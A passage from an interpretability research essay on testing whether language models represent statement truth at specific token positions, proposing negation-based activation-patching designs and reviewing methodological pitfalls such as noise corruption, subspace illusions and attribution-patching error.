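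The best published evidence against the association reading comes from Marks and Tegmark, who computed a mass-mean direction from city statements and their negations together. Among the negated statements, the false ones pair a city with its associated country, so if "not" leaves the association signal unchanged, averaging over both sets cancels association and keeps truth. In LLaMA-2-13B, shifting states along this direction moved false statements towards TRUE slightly further than using the direction from plain statements alone (0.85 against 0.77). Later layers therefore seem to respond to something other than association. However, the shift adds that signal to the model's states, so the unaltered states may still carry a different one.

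The signal may also be narrower than truth in general. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B at layer 15 and tested it on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along most directions specific to one domain made the model more truthful, but steering along the direction shared by all domains made it less truthful.

### A design that separates truth from association

The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment. The recipient prompt ends with "Toronto is not in Canada." and the usual request for a verdict, so the right answer is FALSE. A researcher replaces only the hidden state on its full stop, using one of three donors:

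| Donor | Truth | Association | Answer if the state holds truth | Answer if it holds association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago is in Canada. | False | Weak | FALSE | TRUE |
| Toronto is in Canada. | True | Strong | TRUE | FALSE |
| Chicago is not in Canada. | True | Weak | TRUE | TRUE |

In the first row, both statements are false. If the full stop holds the statement's truth value, the patch replaces one "false" with another and the answer stays FALSE. If it holds the strength of the association, the patch replaces a strong association with a weak one. Later layers then apply the "not" still in the recipient prompt, and the answer flips to TRUE.

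The first row isn't enough alone, because the answer would also stay FALSE if the patch had no effect. The second row reverses the predictions, so the patch must change the answer if the patched state holds truth. In the third row, the patch should flip the answer under both readings, which checks that a patch at this position can change the answer.

The city reading makes the same predictions as association in every row. Copying the state at the full stop of "Lima is in Peru." into "Chicago is in Canada." would distinguish the city reading from truth. If the state holds the statement's truth value, the answer becomes TRUE. If it holds only Lima or its country, later layers compare Peru with Canada and the answer stays FALSE.

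Two other explanations would remain. The patched state could hold the answer the model is preparing to give, which would behave like truth unless the labels in the donor's examples were also reversed. The state could also hold the association and the presence or absence of "not" separately, for later layers to combine. Patching the whole state can't distinguish this from a state that already holds the verdict, because either way it transfers everything needed to produce one.

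#### Is "not" still available after the full stop?

The association column assumes that later layers can still find "not" in the recipient. Research on negation suggests that they can, but indirectly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In these models, attention first moves information about "not" to the negated word. Heads in the middle layers then pass a combined representation, such as "not amphibian", to the last token.

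In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) patched individual attention routes in Gemma 3 12B on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". The direct route from "not" to the last token had little effect. The main route went from "not" to words like "the capital of" at layers 8 to 11, and from there to the last token at layers 22 to 25.

If statements work the same way, the recipient's representation of "Canada" already contains information about "not", and the model can read it from there at the colon. The researcher should therefore not patch "Canada" along with the full stop, because that would remove this copy of "not" and the two interpretations would predict nearly the same results.

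The result may also depend on the layer. In LLaMA-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, probes' predictions reverse on negated statements in early layers and recover in the middle layers. Patching the full stop in a lower layer might therefore have the effect expected if the model represents association there, while patching it a few layers higher might have the effect expected for truth. Identifying the layer where the effect changes would be more informative than giving a single yes or no answer for the whole model.

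#### Models that ignore "not"

The design only works for statements that the model judges correctly, and models handle negation badly. Yoon and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Models that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. Zhou and colleagues tested six open models, which preferred the right word on 92% to 97% of plain prompts but on only 45% to 58% of negated ones.

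These tests asked for a completion, not a verdict, so they give only a rough idea of how often a model would mislabel "Toronto is not in Canada". A researcher should keep only the cities for which the model labels all four versions correctly, and include a negated statement among the labelled examples. The log-probability difference is also a better measure here than the number of flipped answers. In Zhou's experiment, adding "not" moved the models' preferences in the right direction for 95% to 98% of pairs, even though the answer was often still wrong.

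### Does the prompt create the site?

The two labelled statements in the Toronto prompt lead the model to predict a request for a verdict, and only for that reason might it compute at the full stop whether the third statement is true. In ordinary text, the activations at the full stop might contain nothing that affects later output.

Earlier sentences change how a model represents the truth of later ones. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) trained truth probes on Llama-2 and OLMo models and put premises before the statement under test. Relevant premises shifted the probes' output, as they should, but so did irrelevant ones. When Schouten and colleagues moved a premise's hidden state along a truth direction, the later statement's representation moved along the same direction. They conclude that such directions are one causal link in the model's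 inference, perhaps among several. Two examples labelled TRUE and FALSE can therefore change how the model represents the truth of the statement that follows them.

The main reply is that a truth signal exists without the examples. Marks and Tegmark derived their directions from statements alone, so that the model was not "primed" to consider truth, and these directions still changed verdicts in a prompt with examples. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) follows the same protocol with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, applying the direction in a prompt with four labelled examples. It shuffles the examples for each statement so that no single order can determine the result.

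Two other findings bear on this. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on city statements without a question or examples, and the probes separated true from false almost perfectly, although the probe direction was very different with a prompt about correctness. Ravfogel and colleagues changed what Llama-3-8B predicted after false sentences by shifting its states along a truth direction, using text that contained no request for a verdict. The second result is stronger evidence because the experiment measured the model's output.

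Neither experiment takes the full stop's state from a statement without the examples. A simple test would be to copy that state from "Toronto is in Canada." on its own into the Chicago prompt with its examples. If the answer flips, the model had put the relevant information on the full stop without being asked to judge the statement.

Another test would make the request unpredictable. Half the examples could ask whether the statement is true, and the other half whether the city's name has more than six letters, with the question always after the full stop. If the site arises because the request is predictable, patching at the full stop should have a smaller effect, and patching at the colon a larger one.

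### Carrying a verdict and computing it

Even if the full stop passes all of these tests and does represent whether the statement is true, the model may have computed this somewhere else. Patching any state on the route from the city's name to the answer can change the answer, including the colon's state in the last layers, where the model only has to output the label. A bright cell in the grid therefore shows that a state is on this route, but not that the model judged the statement there.

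Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, make this objection about activation patching in general. A component may look decisive because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier ones. Their alternative exchanges weights instead of activations. They start with a base model and a version of it that further training has made better at a task, and run both on the same input. Then they move one component's weights from the trained model into the base model and measure

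$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{F(\text{base with the new weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}$$

where *F* is the similarity between a chosen hidden state and a direction that represents the task. A high share suggests that the training wrote part of the ability into those weights. A component that only relays a signal should score low, because its new weights have nothing to relay in the base model.

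Sun and colleagues applied this to instruction following. The signal probably originated in shallow layers, attention heads in the middle layers gathered and routed it, and later components turned it into a response. If judging truth has a similar structure, activation patching in the middle layers would find where the signal is gathered and miss its source.

Weight patching for truth would need two models with the same architecture, only one of which can judge statements. The OLMo-3-7B checkpoints that Elhelo and colleagues studied are candidates, since that model learned to judge statements only late in pretraining. However, weight patching can't identify a component that already performed its function in the earlier checkpoint, even if the judgement depends on it.

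The negation design can narrow the search without a second model. Running it on "Canada" as well as on the full stop could show which state behaves like truth earliest. If the state at "Canada" behaves like truth at layer 10 and the state at the full stop does so only at layer 12, the model has formed the verdict by layer 10, and the full stop probably received a copy.

Whether the model computes truth at the patched point matters for explaining a wrong judgement or correcting how the model reaches it, because both require finding where the judgement forms. Monitoring a model's judgements only requires a point where they are available.

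### Copies that hide one another

Patching can also miss a site that matters. Pandey's shared heads carried a signal that several large models could do without, and two positions can similarly hide each other's effects. If "Canada" and the full stop both hold the verdict, and later layers answer TRUE only when the two agree, patching either position alone would show no effect, even though together they decide the answer.

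The remedy is to patch sets of positions and layers together, but larger patches show less about location, and replacing every state always closes the gap. A control used in *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) helps with this. The paper measures how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by patching the states at the reasoning tokens. As a placebo, it then patches the same number of randomly chosen other tokens and averages over several draws. For a joint patch of "Canada" and the full stop, the placebo would patch two other random tokens from the same prompt.

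### How the choice of method changes the map

#### Noise or swapped words

The first maps of factual recall came from adding random noise to the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda tested how much this choice mattered in the same model, GPT-2 XL. On 145 pairs of prompts, they compared adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time, at the subject's last token.

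The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur in normal use. Their evidence comes from the name-finishing task in GPT-2 small, where one head normally detects that a name has appeared twice. Under noise, it largely stopped doing so, and the measurements made it look harmful to the task. They don't claim that results from noise are wrong, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did. They recommend swapping words, as the Toronto and Chicago prompts do. The older recall maps were made with noise and the truth grid with swapped words, so comparing them layer by layer is risky.

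#### Patching along one direction

A patch along a single direction seems more precise than a patch of a whole state, but it can create an effect that the model doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how. Take two perpendicular directions inside a component. One differs between the donor and recipient runs but has no influence on the output. The other could influence the output but has the same value in both runs, so it is dormant. Now patch along a third direction, halfway between them:

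$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

In an invented example, the disconnected direction has the value 4 in the donor and 0 in the recipient, and the dormant direction has the value 0 in both. The donor's value along *v* is 4/√2, or about 2.8, and the recipient's is 0. The patch adds this difference along *v*, which raises both original directions by 2. The dormant direction now has the value 2, which it had in neither run, so the output changes. Patching the whole state would have set the dormant direction to the donor's 0 and left the output unchanged.

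In GPT-2 models, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to change the output on the name-finishing task. They found one in a feed-forward layer that seemed to record the position of a name, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also link this effect to editing facts in a model's weights, where an edit can succeed even if the fact isn't stored in the weights it changes. A successful edit is therefore no better proof of location than a successful patch.

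They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem than the inside of a feed-forward layer, where the output step discards many directions. Every later layer takes the residual stream as input, so probably few of its directions have no influence. The shifts in *The Geometry of Truth* are further protected when the direction is the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Adding it moves the average false activation exactly onto the average true one, so no dormant direction gets an unusual value on average, at least for statements like those used to compute the direction. This protection is weaker when a direction computed from statements about cities is used to shift statements about translations. It doesn't cover directions from logistic regression, because shifting along them matches only the probe's score.

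#### Estimates from gradients

Attribution patching adds a third source of error, because it replaces the experiment with an estimate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* breaks down the effect of a patch into

$$\text{true effect} = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Here *δ* is the donor value minus the recipient value, *g* is the gradient of the output score, and *H* contains the score's second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes as the patch is applied. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term. The second-order term usually accounts for most of the error, and it comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Earlier corrections included only the curvature of the patched component, but the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it.

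Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives a reliability score. If the first term, the original estimate, is 2 and the second is −1.5, the score is 0.75 and the corrected estimate is 0.5. Computing the correction takes about three times as long as a single backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

The second term grows with the square of the size of the patch. Replacing a whole hidden state is a large patch, so the shortcut is probably least reliable for grids like the one for Chicago and Toronto. It is more reliable for choosing which neurons to test. Yoon and colleagues picked neurons by their estimated effects, then restored the neurons' actual values on new prompts and compared the results with those for random neurons.

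#### Erasing the signal

Erasing all linear information about truth is an independent check. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), removing a single direction lowered the accuracy of correctness probes to chance in five models, although this tests what probes can read, not what the models answer. Erasure at one layer may also be incomplete, since *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) found that one attention step after erasure, a signal was nearly as readable as before.

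### Controls for a convincing study

To claim that a model computes truth at a given position, a study would need most of the following:

- Matched pairs that swap words instead of adding noise, many of them, and only those where the model labels both statements correctly.
- Patches in both directions, measured by the log-probability difference, with a check that TRUE and FALSE together keep most of the probability.
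- Negated donors, such as "Chicago is in Canada." copied into "Toronto is not in Canada.", at every layer where the ordinary patch works.
- Donors about an unrelated city and country, to rule out a later comparison with the recipient's country.
- Donors whose examples have reversed labels, to separate a verdict from a prepared answer.
- The same patch with a donor that contains no examples and no request, and ideally a measure of the output that doesn't involve a verdict.
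- Joint patches of the last word and the full stop, with the same number of random positions as a placebo.
- For any single direction, a patch of the whole component as well. If the direction changes the answer and the whole component doesn't, the direction may be working through a dormant pathway.
- Actual patches for every component that a gradient estimate puts on the shortlist, and for a sample of those it leaves out.
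- A search for earlier states that already behave like truth. If "Canada" does so two layers before the full stop, the full stop is where the model keeps the verdict, and the study should look for the computation at "Canada" or before it.
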